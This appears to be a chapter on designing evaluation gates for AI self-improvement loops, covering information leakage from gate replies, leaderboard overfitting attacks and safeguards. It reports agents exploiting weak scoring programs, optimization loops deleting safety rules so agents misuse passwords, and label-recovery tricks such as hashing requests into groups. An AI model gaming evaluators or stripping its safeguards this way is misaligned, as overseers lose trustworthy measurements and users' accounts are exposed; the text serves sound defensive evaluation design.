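A candidate can raise the pass rate while allowing more harmful requests. The 500 gate requests include 75 harmful ones that the filter should block. If the candidate is more lenient than the baseline, the 35 requests it fixed could all be harmless ones that the baseline wrongly blocked, and the 20 it broke could all be harmful ones that it now allows. The lift would still be 3.0 points, so the team needs a separate limit on how many harmful requests the filter allows.

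In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) describes a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts and tools. Its gate rejects a change if the score falls by more than 0.03 on either the visible or the hidden tasks, or if the cost exceeds 1.5 times the current version's. A person reviews any gain above 0.3. This review is sensible because the system's agents had exploited weak scoring programs four times, and such a large gain may mean that they have found another weakness.

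Only one change, a set of four lessons that the system had written from its earlier runs, reached Ganesan's gate. It raised the score on visible tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the hidden score at 1.000. But it cost 2.02 times as much, and the gate rejected it. Because the hidden score was already perfect, those tasks could show a regression but not an improvement.

Schröder specifies a release gate with four checks. The candidate has to win a paired comparison, retain what earlier releases could do, maintain its performance on a set of general tasks, and behave the same when served to users as it did after training. A separate retention check is worthwhile because a higher total can hide losses. In the last round of the main experiment, each new version failed 14% to 30% of the exam questions its predecessor had answered correctly, even though every total rose. Much of this loss was training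 noise. That experiment used a simpler gate instead of the four checks, accepting any net gain on a development set. All 12 candidates passed, including one that gained 25 examples and lost 19.

Requiring a candidate to pass every check rejects more good candidates, though it doesn't make false acceptances more likely. If a good candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent checks, it has only a 66% chance of passing all four. Accepting a candidate that improves on any one of several measures rejects fewer good candidates but lets through more that improved only by chance.

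A check that produces no result should count as failed. In AGO's version of this rule, missing evidence leads to human review or a verdict of "not evaluable", never to promotion. AGO also records the reason, so nobody mistakes a missing measurement for a bad one.

The same rule applies to single examples. Suppose a candidate crashes on 30 of the 500 requests and passes 425 of the rest. If the evaluator leaves out the crashes, the pass rate is 90.4%. Counting them as failures gives 85.0%, which is below the baseline. The evaluator should repeat the run for both versions if its own equipment caused the crashes.

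Some measurement failures look like ordinary results. While Nakajima's loop was being developed, a software error kept the prompt repairs from reaching the model under test, so they changed nothing and scored zero, and the loop discarded them all. Testing the gate with a deliberately bad change that it should reject and an obviously good one that it should accept would have exposed the error.

AI graders can also fail without any visible error. Zeloni and colleagues tested a cheap one on 1,200 answers, and all of its output was correctly formatted. But it scored answers supported by their source documents above unsupported ones only about 60% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. AGO therefore requires a comparison with human labels before a grader's scores can influence a release.

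### Losses that the gate doesn't measure

A gate can enforce only what it measures. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied this limit with AI agents whose instructions contained overlapping safeguards. In one environment, the agent's notes sometimes held another user's password, and four rules discouraged the agent from using it. With the main model, two of these rules were each enough to prevent misuse, so deleting one caused almost no visible harm while the other still worked.

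The researchers ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In most loops, each round proposed deleting one safeguard, and the gate compared the versions with and without it on about 40 tasks. In the password environment, deletions made little difference to task success, but a gate that accepted any improvement let through 48% of them by chance. Five of its six loops ended with an agent that misused passwords. A gate that required a significant paired result accepted 4% of deletions, and none of its six loops ended with an agent that misused passwords.

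The paired test no longer protected the safeguards when they made the agent less successful. In a second environment, the agent had to clear old entries from a computer system within three steps, and checking with the owner beforehand used one of them. The main model completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Across three models, the paired gate accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete the owner check, the only safeguard that was sufficient by itself. These deletions did improve task success, so the test was working correctly.

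Using more tasks per gate decision made this worse. When the owner check reduced task success by 15 points, all six agents stayed safe with 20 tasks per decision, but none did with 40. A larger gate set detects smaller improvements, including those that come from removing a safeguard.

Testing directly for harm caught most of the dangerous deletions but missed the loss of backup rules. That loss became visible when the researchers took agents that were still safe with the original model and ran them with a weaker one. Agents from gates without a paired test misused passwords in 30% of runs, against 0.4% for those from the paired gate. The weaker model could complete only about 5% of ordinary tasks, so few teams would deploy it, and with two stronger models the gap was 2.5 percentage points. Most of the deletions were planted, so the results show how gates respond to such proposals but not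 how often real optimizers make them.

So and colleagues tested two remedies. The simpler one forbids changes to the safety rules. This kept the text of the rules intact, but one agent acquired a new tip elsewhere in its instructions that advised against extra account checks. The other remedy removes each remaining safeguard in turn and accepts a candidate only if it stays safe every time. No agent became unsafe under this rule, but it reduced task success by 35 points in the second environment. It also didn't stop an AI proposer from weakening a safeguard's wording without deleting it.

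## How much each reply reveals about the gate examples

The filter team's proposer never reads a gate request, but it reads the evaluator's replies, which depend on those requests. Bits measure how much a reply can convey. One bit can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the evaluator accepted a candidate, and k bits can distinguish 2^k possibilities. A reply with N possible values therefore carries at most log₂ N bits.

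### Counting the bits

An accept-or-reject reply on the filter's gate of 500 examples carries at most 1 bit. An exact count can take 501 values, from 0 to 500, and carries at most log₂ 501, or about 9 bits. A list of which examples failed can take 2^500 values and carries up to 500 bits. English has roughly one bit per character for a reader who guesses well from context, so the text of 500 requests of 200 characters each would carry about 100,000 bits.

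Over 20 replies, the limits add up to 20 bits for accept or reject, 179 for exact counts and 10,000 for lists of failures.

Most replies reveal less than the limit, because the proposer can partly predict them. If a candidate's true pass rate is known to be 86%, the count will probably fall between about 415 and 445, and the exact number reveals about 5 bits on average. A candidate no better than the baseline has a 2% chance of passing the exact test, so learning whether it passed reveals 0.14 bits on average.

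Dwork and colleagues point out that keeping the average information in a reply low doesn't protect a team against rare events. Suppose a gate set has a one-in-a-million chance of making a particular bad system look good when nobody used the gate to choose that system. If the proposer first sees a reply with only two possible values, that chance can rise to at most two in a million. If the reply instead has many possible values but carries one bit on average, the chance can rise to about 2.5%. A reliable guarantee therefore has to count every possible reply, including the unlikely ones.

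*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) counts bits this way for organisations that correct a published rule without sharing the private records behind their corrections. In the main experiments, each correction is one of 127 standard declarations, so it reveals at most log₂ 127, or about 7 bits, about the records to the other organisations. A neutral body also receives a score for each correction, the number of records it fixes minus the number it breaks, but does not publish it. O'Hare calculates that publishing the score would add log₂(n + 1) bits for n records, or about 5 bits for 30 records.

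A few bits can be enough to expose a small secret. In one of O'Hare's pilots, the organisations voted on each other's proposals. One organisation submitted nine proposals and used another's votes to estimate that organisation's private limit as 37, when the true value was 38. Nine yes-or-no votes can distinguish up to 512 possibilities. Publishing only the vote total did not prevent this when a third organisation had no evidence about the relevant cases, presumably because the third organisation's vote stayed the same and any change in the total came from the organisation being probed.

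The count also has to include everything the proposer can observe. O'Hare's limit excludes timing, for example, so an organisation could reveal more by when it submits a correction. A gate has the same weakness if the proposer can see how long each test took.

### The description-length bound

Suppose that the proposer's choices depend on the gate set only through the transcript, and that M different transcripts are possible. If the gate has n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final system's gate score differs from its true pass rate by at most

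$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is a description-length bound, because log₂ M is the number of bits needed to describe which transcript occurred. Dwork and colleagues proved a general version, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) states it in this form. The proof has four steps.

1. Take one system that nobody chose by looking at the gate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its gate score misses its true pass rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
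2. Hold fixed everything else that influences the proposer, including the proposal examples and any random choices it makes. Each possible transcript now leads to exactly one final system. In principle, someone could write down all M systems before the evaluator draws the gate examples, so step 1 applies to each of them.
3. The chance that at least one of the M systems misses by more than ε is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is 2Me^(−2nε²).
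4. Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. The system that the proposer actually produces is one of the M, so whenever the bound holds for all of them, it holds for that one.

The proof makes no assumption about how the proposer works, so it covers a careful engineer, an AI agent and someone deliberately trying to beat the gate. Dwork and colleagues' version also covers mistakes other than an inflated score. If some bad outcome has a chance of at most β for each fixed transcript, that chance is at most Mβ when the transcript depends on the gate.

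The number of possible transcripts multiplies with each reply, so twenty accept-or-reject replies allow 2^20 transcripts, or about a million. For a single system fixed in advance, the chance that its score on a 500-example gate is off by more than 13.2 points is at most one in 21 million. With a million possible systems, one for each transcript, the chance that any score is off by that much is at most 5%.

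The table gives the guarantee for n = 500 and δ = 0.05.

| What the proposer learns from each of 20 queries | Possible values | Bits per reply | Largest gap after 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (system fixed in advance) | 1 | 0 | 6.1 points |
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1 | 13.2 points |
| Exact count | 501 | 9.0 | 35.8 points |
| Separate counts for harmful and harmless requests | 32,376 | 15.0 | 46.0 points |
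| List of failed examples | 2^500 | 500 | no guarantee |

A single exact count widens the margin from 6.1 points to 10.0, about as much as nine accept-or-reject replies. One list of failures widens it to 59 points, and after three lists it exceeds 100, so the bound no longer excludes any result.

Written comments can also reveal a lot about the gate examples. Bertran and colleagues apply the bound to messages written in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one comment of up to 32 tokens from the evaluator would give a margin of 62 points. This figure overstates the danger because the bound counts every string of tokens as a possible comment, and nearly all of those strings are gibberish. An evaluator that chooses from ten standard messages would add only 3.3 bits per message.

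To keep the margin to 5 points after 20 replies, the team would need about 3,500 gate examples if each reply is only accept or reject, and about 43,500 if each reply gives an exact count.

### Reading the guarantee

The 6.1 points in the first row is wider than the usual 95% range for one fixed filter on 500 examples, which is about 3 points either way, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every pass rate and sample size. Bertran and colleagues also use a sharper inequality for results that are either right or wrong, which can cut the margin by up to half when the pass rate is far from 50%. With this inequality, the true pass rate of a filter that scores 89% on the gate could be at most 4 points lower if the filter was fixed in advance, 10 points lower after 20 accept-or-reject replies, and 33 points lower after 20 exact counts.

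If the 500 requests came from 100 customers with five each, the safe approach is to treat each customer's average as one observation, which widens the margin after 20 accept-or-reject replies from 13 points to 30. The table's margins are for a pass rate. The same proof gives margins twice as wide for a lift over a fixed baseline, where an example can count as −1 as well as 1.

These figures are worst-case limits and don't predict how much a team will overfit. A proposer would come close to the limit only by using nearly every distinction between transcripts to fit the particular gate examples, and ordinary development uses far fewer. If a team writes 20 candidates before seeing any reply and then releases the one with the highest count, only 20 final systems are possible, however detailed the replies are. M is therefore 20, and the margin is 8.2 points. The expected excess is smaller than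 the margin, and was 2.9 points in the earlier example of 20 equal candidates.

A useless bound is also no evidence of overfitting. If a filter scores 89% after 20 exact counts, the table guarantees only that its true pass rate is above 53%, but the true rate may well be 88%. Likewise, a developer who reads a list of failures may fix a general fault, even though the theorem then guarantees nothing. The team can use the report set to check whether the filter has overfitted.

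### When the gate accepts few candidates

The margin for accept-or-reject replies shrinks if the gate accepts only a few candidates, because there are far fewer possible sequences of 20 replies with only a few acceptances than sequences in which each reply could go either way. Dwork and colleagues used the same observation in SparseValidate, one of their methods for reusing a held-out set.

Bertran and colleagues work this out for a one-bit variant of the Ladder, the leaderboard method. The reply states only whether the new model beats the best one so far. The first model always does, because it has nothing to beat. By the time of the j-th improvement, the proposer has learned only which of the other queries brought the remaining j − 1 improvements. With at most T queries, the number of possible patterns is at most

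$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1},$$

and this replaces M in the bound. The team also has to set a maximum number of improvements in advance and divide δ among them.

With 5,000 validation examples, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues get a margin of 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. The seventh has about 14 million possible patterns. Without a limit on improvements, it would have 2^49 patterns, or about 563 trillion, and its margin would be 6.1 points. There is a 95% probability that all seven margins hold at once, so a team can conclude that the seventh model is truly better than the first if its score is more than 7.1 points higher, the sum of their margins.

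The saving is smaller on the filter's gate. If the team submits 20 candidates and stops after three acceptances, the margin for the third accepted candidate is 11.0 points instead of 13.2. The gate has only 500 examples, so even a system fixed in advance has a margin of 6.1 points.

### Recovering labels from exact counts

A single exact count doesn't identify any failed example, but several counts together can. Suppose the proposer can choose the filter's prediction on each gate example separately. It starts with the baseline's predictions, which are correct on 430 of the 500 examples, and reverses the first one. The count rises to 431 if that prediction was wrong and falls to 429 if it was right. Because the filter has only two labels, either result reveals the correct label. Repeating this for every example recovers all 500 labels in 500 queries.

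Changing several predictions at once takes fewer queries. Four examples need only three:

- Reversing predictions 1, 2 and 3 gives a count of 431. Two of them must have been wrong, because correcting two mistakes and making a new one raises the count by one.
- Reversing 1, 2 and 4 also gives 431, so two of these were wrong as well. Predictions 3 and 4 must therefore have been both right or both wrong.
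- Reversing 1, 3 and 4 gives 429, so only one of these was wrong. It can't have been 3 or 4, since those two match, so it was 1. The first result then shows that 2 was the other wrong prediction.

The same three queries would identify any other combination of right and wrong among the four. Mathematicians call this the coin-weighing problem: finding the counterfeit coins in a pile by weighing chosen groups. The number of queries needed per example falls as the number of examples grows. For large n, about 2n/log₂ n queries are enough, or roughly 112 for n = 500. No method can always succeed with fewer than 56, because each count carries at most 9 bits and the labels contain up to 500 bits. With accept-or-reject replies, the minimum is 500 queries.

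In *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, Acharya and Suresh (2019) connect test sets to the problem of reconstructing a hidden sequence from Hamming distances. The Hamming distance between two sequences is the number of positions where they differ, so a count of 445 correct out of 500 means the predictions are at a Hamming distance of 55 from the correct labels. They trace the problem to a 1963 paper by Erdős and Rényi and to the game Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden sequence and learns how many positions are right.

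An attacker can inflate a score long before recovering every label. Suppose that the labels on 500 examples are as unpredictable as coin flips, so no system can have a true pass rate above 50%. The attacker divides the examples into 20 groups of 25 and first predicts "allowed" for all of them. Each of the next 19 queries switches one group to "not allowed", and the change in the count shows how many examples in that group have each label. The attacker finds the numbers for the last group by subtraction, then predicts the more common label in each group, which is right for 14.5 of the 25 examples on average. The final system passes about 290 of the 500, or 58%, although its true pass rate is still 50%.

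Twenty exact counts thus produced a gap of 8 points, when the table allows up to 36. Acharya and Suresh use a similar grouping and show how far any such attack can go. For k queries, m possible labels and n examples, the largest possible excess over guessing is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k}{mn}},\ \frac{k}{n}\right\}.$$

For the filter, quadrupling the number of queries would therefore roughly double the excess at first. Beyond about 250 queries, the excess would grow in proportion to the number of queries. More labels make the early stage of the attack less effective, so a two-label task like the filter's is the easiest target.

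The attack also works less well on a system that is already accurate. The baseline is right on 86% of requests, so reversing a group of 25 predictions would usually add far more errors than it corrected. Reversing one prediction at a time for 20 queries would find about three of the baseline's 70 mistakes on average, enough to raise the gate score by 0.6 points.

Making the proposer submit all its candidates together doesn't prevent the attack, because the 20 group queries are fixed in advance and only the final system depends on the replies. Acharya and Suresh's optimal attacks have the same structure. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar point about data in general. An analyst can reconstruct nearly all of a dataset from exact counting queries chosen beforehand, if the number of queries is proportional to the dataset's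 size. The analyst can then use the reconstruction to design one more query whose average on that dataset is far from its true value. Without that last query, the number of examples needed for accurate answers would have grown only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

### Why hidden inputs make this harder

These attacks are easiest when the attacker can see the inputs and set the prediction on each one. A leaderboard that publishes its test inputs and accepts a file of predictions allows both. The filter's proposer instead submits a program, which the evaluator runs on requests the proposer hasn't read. To reverse the decision on a single gate request, the program needs a rule that matches only that request, but the proposer doesn't know what the request contains.

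An honest developer would try rules that affect groups of requests with something in common. For example, reversing the filter's decision whenever a request mentions passwords might change twelve gate results or none. If it changes twelve, the count shows the net effect on them. If the rule fixes ten and breaks two, it will probably also help with new requests about passwords, because it applies to a kind of request rather than to particular gate examples.

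Hiding the inputs is not a complete defence, and Acharya and Suresh extend their results to attackers who can't see the inputs. The proposer doesn't need to read any gate text to write a program that uses a hash of each request to assign it to one of 20 groups. About 25 gate requests will fall into each group, and the same 20 queries will reveal the more common label in each. With 5,000 groups, most non-empty ones will contain only one gate request, so the proposer can isolate individual examples. It would need many more queries, because about 90% of the groups would be empty.

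The evaluator can look for this in a candidate's source code, since a filter has no legitimate reason to base its decisions on a hash of the request. The check is much harder when the candidate is a trained model, because a similar arbitrary rule could be hidden in its parameters.

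## Choosing what the gate sends back and how often

The evaluator can send the proposer anything from a full record of every run to nothing. A detailed reply helps the proposer repair faults, but it also turns gate examples into proposal examples. Keeping the reply brief protects the gate, though the proposer then has to guess why a candidate failed. A brief reply is usually enough for the filter team, because it is allowed to read the failures on its 800 proposal requests.

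### From full traces to silence

| Reply | What the proposer gains | What the gate loses |
|---|---|---|
| Traces (a record of each step in every run) | Sees where each failure began | All of its examples, which now belong in the proposal set |
| Failed examples | Can write a fix for each failure | Its independence, because fixes can target those examples |
| Counts by category | Learns which kinds of request got worse | Single results, if a category is small |
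| One exact total | Can rank candidates and measure lift | A little per query, but hundreds of designed queries can recover every label |
| Rounded total | Learns roughly how good a candidate is | Slightly less than with an exact total |
| Accept or reject | Learns whether to keep a change | At most one bit per query |
| Nothing | Nothing until development ends | Nothing, but the set no longer guides releases |

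A list of failed examples is unsafe to return even with the text removed. If a proposer learns that example 17 passes with one candidate and fails with another, it can merge the two candidates and check whether the example still passes. An automated proposer can do this for hundreds of examples without reading any of them.

Extra statistics can also reveal more than the evaluator intended. The proposer knows from the totals of 445 and 430 that fixes outnumber breaks by 15. If the evaluator then reports the exact test's p-value of 5.8%, the proposer can work out that the candidate fixed 35 requests and broke 20, because no other pair with that difference gives 5.8%.

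For most product teams, a sensible compromise is to send the total only when the candidate is accepted. If the filter team accepts any lift of at least 2 points, the reply could look like this:

```
Candidate:          filter-c07
Baseline:           filter-v12
Requests completed: 500 of 500
Decision:           ACCEPT (lift of at least 2.0 points)
Passed:             445 (baseline 430)
Lift:               +3.0 points
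Harmful requests:   within limit
Queries used:       7 of 20
Manifest hash:      9f2c41...
```

For a rejected candidate, the evaluator leaves out the total, the lift and the line about harmful requests. The drawback is that the proposer gets no information about whether the candidate failed narrowly or badly, but this also prevents it from building on differences of one or two requests between rejected candidates. If the gate accepts at most three of 20 candidates, the worst-case margin from the description-length bound is about 17 points, compared with 36 when every reply contains an exact count.

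### Counts for small groups

Suppose the evaluator adds counts by language, and the gate contains four requests in Portuguese. A count of "four of four passed" or "none of four passed" reveals all four results, and "three of four" leaves only four possibilities. The proposer still hasn't read the requests, but this last count shows that changing how the filter handles Portuguese could gain 0.2 points on the gate. The proposer may then write a change that does little for Portuguese requests in general.

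Leaving a small group's count out of the report doesn't hide it if the proposer can work it out by subtraction. Suppose the evaluator reports 445 passes in total, with 268 of 300 in English and 174 of 196 in Spanish. The other three passes must be in Portuguese. Overlapping groups cause the same problem. If 445 of all 500 requests passed, and 444 of the 499 from existing customers passed, then the single request from a new customer passed.

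Subtracting the counts in two replies can also reveal the result on a single request. If the evaluator adds one request to the gate and the count is still 445 when the same candidate is resubmitted, the candidate failed the new request.

These examples suggest some rules for the filter's gate:

- The evaluator fixes the categories before the first query, and the proposer can't request others.
- The categories don't overlap.
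- Each has at least 50 examples. A smaller count would tell the team little anyway, because at an 86% pass rate the standard deviation is already 4.9 points with 50 examples and 7.8 with 20.
- If a category has fewer than five passes or five failures, the evaluator merges it with another before replying.
- The evaluator never withholds just one category while publishing the total and the rest.
- Examples enter or leave the gate in large batches, never singly.

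The minimums of 50 and five are judgment calls, and a team with a larger gate can set them higher. Each category reported reveals more about the gate, even if the category is large, so the team should ask for only those that could change a decision. The filter's 75 harmful and 425 harmless requests are both large enough groups to report, but the team needs only the "within limit" result to block a filter that has become too lenient.

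### What competitions show entrants

Machine learning competitions have dealt with repeated testing for years. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, describes the usual format of contests such as the Netflix Prize, which began in 2006, and those on Kaggle. Entrants get labelled training data and the inputs of a validation set. The organizers score entries against the validation set's hidden labels and post the scores on a public leaderboard. They use a private test set once, on the last day, to choose the winner. Zheng notes that the winner is often not the entrant at the top of the public leaderboard.

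Kaggle scores submissions on one part of its test data for the public leaderboard and on the rest for the final, private ranking. DREAM, a consortium that has run more than 35 biomedical challenges, divides its data similarly, according to *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016). Chaibub Neto and colleagues add that organizers often limit submissions and round the scores, but they object that submission limits also stop entrants from improving their models.

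Rounding helps only if it is coarse. Kaggle rounded scores to the nearest 0.00001 when Blum and Hardt examined its system in *The Ladder* (2015). On a public leaderboard of 3,600 examples, one more correct answer raises accuracy by about 0.00028, so rounding this finely hides nothing.

### Replying only to clear improvements

Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder as a leaderboard that entrants could query as often as they liked without inflating their scores much. Adapted to the filter's gate with a margin of one point, it works as follows:

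1. The evaluator records the baseline's score, 86%, as the best so far.
2. It runs the next candidate. If the score beats the recorded best by more than one point, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest point, records it as the new best and sends it.
3. Otherwise, the evaluator sends the old best again.

A candidate that passes 434 requests (86.8%) gets the reply "86%". The next one passes 445 and gets "89%". The third passes 448 and the fourth only 421, but both get "89%", so the proposer can't tell them apart.

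The method works because it can send only a few different scores. If the recorded best starts at 86%, it can rise by a point at most 14 times, and every other reply repeats a number the proposer already has. This leaves far fewer possible transcripts than exact scores would. Blum and Hardt prove that the gap between the displayed score and the best true performance so far is at most proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n, for k submissions and n examples. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can make this gap proportional to the square root of k/n.

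They tested this with an attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The attacker submitted random guesses, kept those that scored at least 50%, and took a majority vote among them on each example. The guesses it kept were right slightly more often than chance on average on the 4,000 examples, and the vote combined these small advantages. On the ordinary leaderboard, the final score's excess over 50% grew with the square root of the number of submissions, so quadrupling the submissions doubled the excess. The final submission still scored near 50% on the other 8,000 examples. Zheng ran a similar attack on a leaderboard with 1,000 examples and reached about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

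Against the Ladder, the attacker could use only the guesses that set a new record, and the final score was no higher than would be expected from the luckiest random guess. New records quickly become rare. Among 1,000 equally good random submissions, only seven or eight would be expected to beat every earlier one, even if the Ladder required no minimum improvement.

Rounding alone would not have stopped the attack. The attack provably works on an ordinary leaderboard even when each reply is off by up to 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points on 4,000 examples and 4.5 on the filter's 500 examples.

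Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality through the Ladder. Its rankings were nearly identical to Kaggle's, with only a few neighbouring places changed in the top ten. Kaggle's leaderboard had hardly overfitted in that contest, so the Ladder had little to correct. The replay shows that the method would not have spoiled the ranking. It can't show how entrants would have worked with less feedback, because they had written their submissions after seeing ordinary scores.

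### Choosing the Ladder's margin

The theory requires a wide margin on a small gate set. Zheng simplifies the Ladder to "show the best score so far, rounded" and estimates that a precision of 0.1 needs about 1,000 examples and a precision of 0.01 about a million. By the same rule of thumb, 500 examples support a precision of about 13 points, which is too coarse for a team looking for three-point gains.

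Blum and Hardt offer a more practical variant that sets the margin automatically. It releases a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two versions. For the filter's candidate, one standard error is 1.5 points, so the evaluator would release the 445. They describe this test as a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated use.

Zheng found that the automatic margin can be bypassed by changing very few predictions at a time. If a candidate changes two predictions and both become correct, its lift is two examples and its standard error is only 1.4, so it passes. Repeating this would slowly recover the labels. A fixed minimum lift, such as the filter team's 2 points, prevents this.

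An attacker can also overfit a small hidden set by testing features one at a time. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attacked the Ladder this way with a simulated dataset of 120 samples, split roughly equally into training, leaderboard and final sets, and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. The attacker submitted one model per feature, noted which feature had last improved the displayed score, and then tried adding each of the others to it. After ten rounds, the displayed error was about 0.4, but the true error was about 1, no better than always guessing the average. The attack needs nearly 10,000 submissions, so any realistic query limit would stop it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose LadderBoot, which repeatedly resamples the leaderboard examples and releases an average score, making small improvements harder to trace to one feature.

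### When to add noise

Thresholdout, the reusable holdout method from Dwork and colleagues, compares a candidate's score on visible examples with its score on hidden ones. If the two are close, the evaluator sends the visible score, so the proposer learns only that the hidden score is similar. If they differ by more than a threshold, the evaluator sends the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The evaluator stops replying when the budget reaches zero. The threshold is also slightly noisy, so the proposer can't find its exact value.

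With a threshold of 4 points, a filter that passes 91% of proposal requests and 89% of gate requests would get the reply "91%". One that passes 97% and 89% would get something like "90%", and the budget would fall by one.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 visible and 10,000 hidden examples, each with a random label and 10,000 variables unrelated to it. A simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, reported accuracy was above 63%, although true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

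The threshold that protected the hidden set in this experiment would make the method a poor gate for the filter. If a reply may be off by 4 points, the team can't use it to tell whether a candidate is 3 points better. The budget would also run out quickly, because a proposer that reads failures and fixes them will usually do much better on the visible examples, as Nakajima's loop did in its early run.

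The formal guarantee needs far more data than the experiment used. Keeping every reply within 10 points of the truth requires about 1.1 million hidden examples, using the theorem's constants with 20 queries and a budget of one. Twenty accept-or-reject replies give a 10-point margin with about 880 examples. Dwork and colleagues say the parameter values in their proof aren't intended for direct use, so the 1.1 million figure overstates what a team would need in practice.

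Adding plain noise with a standard deviation of one point to the filter's total would reduce the precision of the measured lift as much as removing nearly a third of the gate examples. A proposer could also submit the same candidate repeatedly and average out the noise, so the evaluator would have to store each reply and reuse it for identical candidates. Even then, the proposer could get new noise by making trivial edits to the candidate.

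Adding noise is therefore worthwhile when the hidden set has tens of thousands of examples and outsiders submit thousands of candidates and need numerical scores. A team with 500 examples and 20 candidates gets more protection from sending back fewer numbers than from adding noise.

### Setting a query budget

The barest useful reply is a yes or no. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose it for scientists who explore one part of their data and confirm hypotheses on another. The scientist learns only whether each hypothesis passed, never the p-value, and stops after a few passes. If each test has a false-positive rate of p, the scientist tries at most s hypotheses and stops after k passes, the chance of confirming any false hypothesis is at most

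$$s^k p.$$

When k is 1, this is the ordinary correction for s hypotheses fixed in advance, even though the scientist chooses each one after seeing the previous results. This works because every reply is "no" until something passes, so someone who knew how the scientist works could list the hypotheses beforehand by assuming that each one fails.

The filter team can use the same reasoning to set a budget. The table shows the lift a candidate needs on the exact test to keep the chance of any false acceptance at or below 5%. It assumes that 55 gate results change and that the team retires the gate after the first acceptance.

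| Candidates allowed | Fixed–broken split needed | Lift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–19 | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 38–17 | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 40–15 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 41–14 | 5.4 points |

Going from 20 to 100 rejected candidates raises the requirement by only 0.4 points. Acceptances raise it more, because the proposer's later choices can depend on which candidates passed. If the team keeps the gate until the third acceptance in 20 queries, the formula requires a split of 45–10, or a lift of 7.0 points. Counting the possible sequences exactly lowers this to 43–12, or 6.2 points. The budget should therefore limit acceptances as well as queries.

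These thresholds would reject most real improvements to a mature product, so many teams will prefer the 2-point rule, even though it gives up the guarantee. That rule accepts about 10% of candidates that are no better than the baseline, so 20 such candidates would produce about two false acceptances if each were compared with the original baseline. A query budget still limits how much luck can accumulate before the team brings in new examples.

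The evaluator should keep one query budget for each gate rather than one for each developer or agent. Zheng shows that the Ladder's possible error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts an entrant controls, and that an entrant who opens a new account for every submission gets all the information an ordinary leaderboard would give. Ten AI agents that share notes are in the same position as an entrant with ten accounts if the gate records each agent's best score separately. A run that crashes because of the evaluator's equipment needn't count as a query, provided the proposer learns only that it crashed.

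### Frequent replies and no replies in practice

Zhao and colleagues' Airbnb study provides some evidence on how much frequent gate replies help. It compared four automatic optimizers that leave the model fixed and improve its prompts and middleware, the code that checks or corrects the model's tool calls. GPT-5.4-mini did the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed most of the changes. The BFCL benchmark, which tests function calling, had 100 repair, 100 gate and 600 scorecard cases. τ²-Retail and τ²-Telecom, which simulate customer service, each had 20 repair, 20 gate and 74 scorecard tasks, and the agent had to succeed in all four attempts at a task to pass it.

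The researchers planned up to 16 runs for each optimizer on each benchmark, using four splits, and excluded runs with infrastructure failures. The unoptimized agent scored 51.0% on BFCL, 18.2% on Retail and 6.1% on Telecom. The table gives the average lift on the scorecard, in points, for the versions that could edit both prompts and middleware. PRISM is the researchers' own method.

| Optimizer | When it used the gate | BFCL | Retail | Telecom |
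|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetterHarness | Every iteration | 10.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| GEPA | Once, at the end | 5.3 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Once, at the end | 7.6 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| PRISM | Every generation | 14.2 | 14.9 | 10.1 |
| PRISM, changed | Once, at the end | 10.7 | 12.9 | 1.4 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because they differ only in when the optimizer consulted the gate. Waiting until the end reduced the average lift by 3.5 points on BFCL and 2.0 on Retail, but the 95% intervals overlap on both. The drop on Telecom was larger, at 8.7 points, but part of it may come from the scoring. Zhao and colleagues scored full PRISM there by combining one original attempt with three that they ran later, while the version that waited was scored with the benchmark's own procedure.

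Frequent use of the gate seems to have helped somewhat, and any overfitting wasn't bad enough to cancel the benefit on the scorecard. PRISM ran for ten generations with three new candidates in each, so this is evidence about dozens of queries, not thousands.

BetterHarness used the gate throughout and did poorly on the customer-service tasks. On Retail, its best run gained 23.0 points and its worst lost 13.5. Zhao and colleagues blame its unrestricted middleware edits, but the version that could edit only prompts had the same best and worst results. The gate's small size may be part of the explanation, because BetterHarness accepted any rise in the pass rate on 20 tasks, and passing one more task by chance raises that rate by five points.

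The study doesn't establish whether totals alone are enough, because it is unclear what information PRISM's proposer received. PRISM runs new candidates on both the repair set and the gate set, labels individual cases as new, recurring, persistent or fixed, and combines candidates when one solves a case that the best one fails. Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether those cases come only from the repair set. If they include gate cases, the proposer received per-example results and the gate set partly served as a proposal set. The reported gains are sound either way, since the search never used the scorecard.

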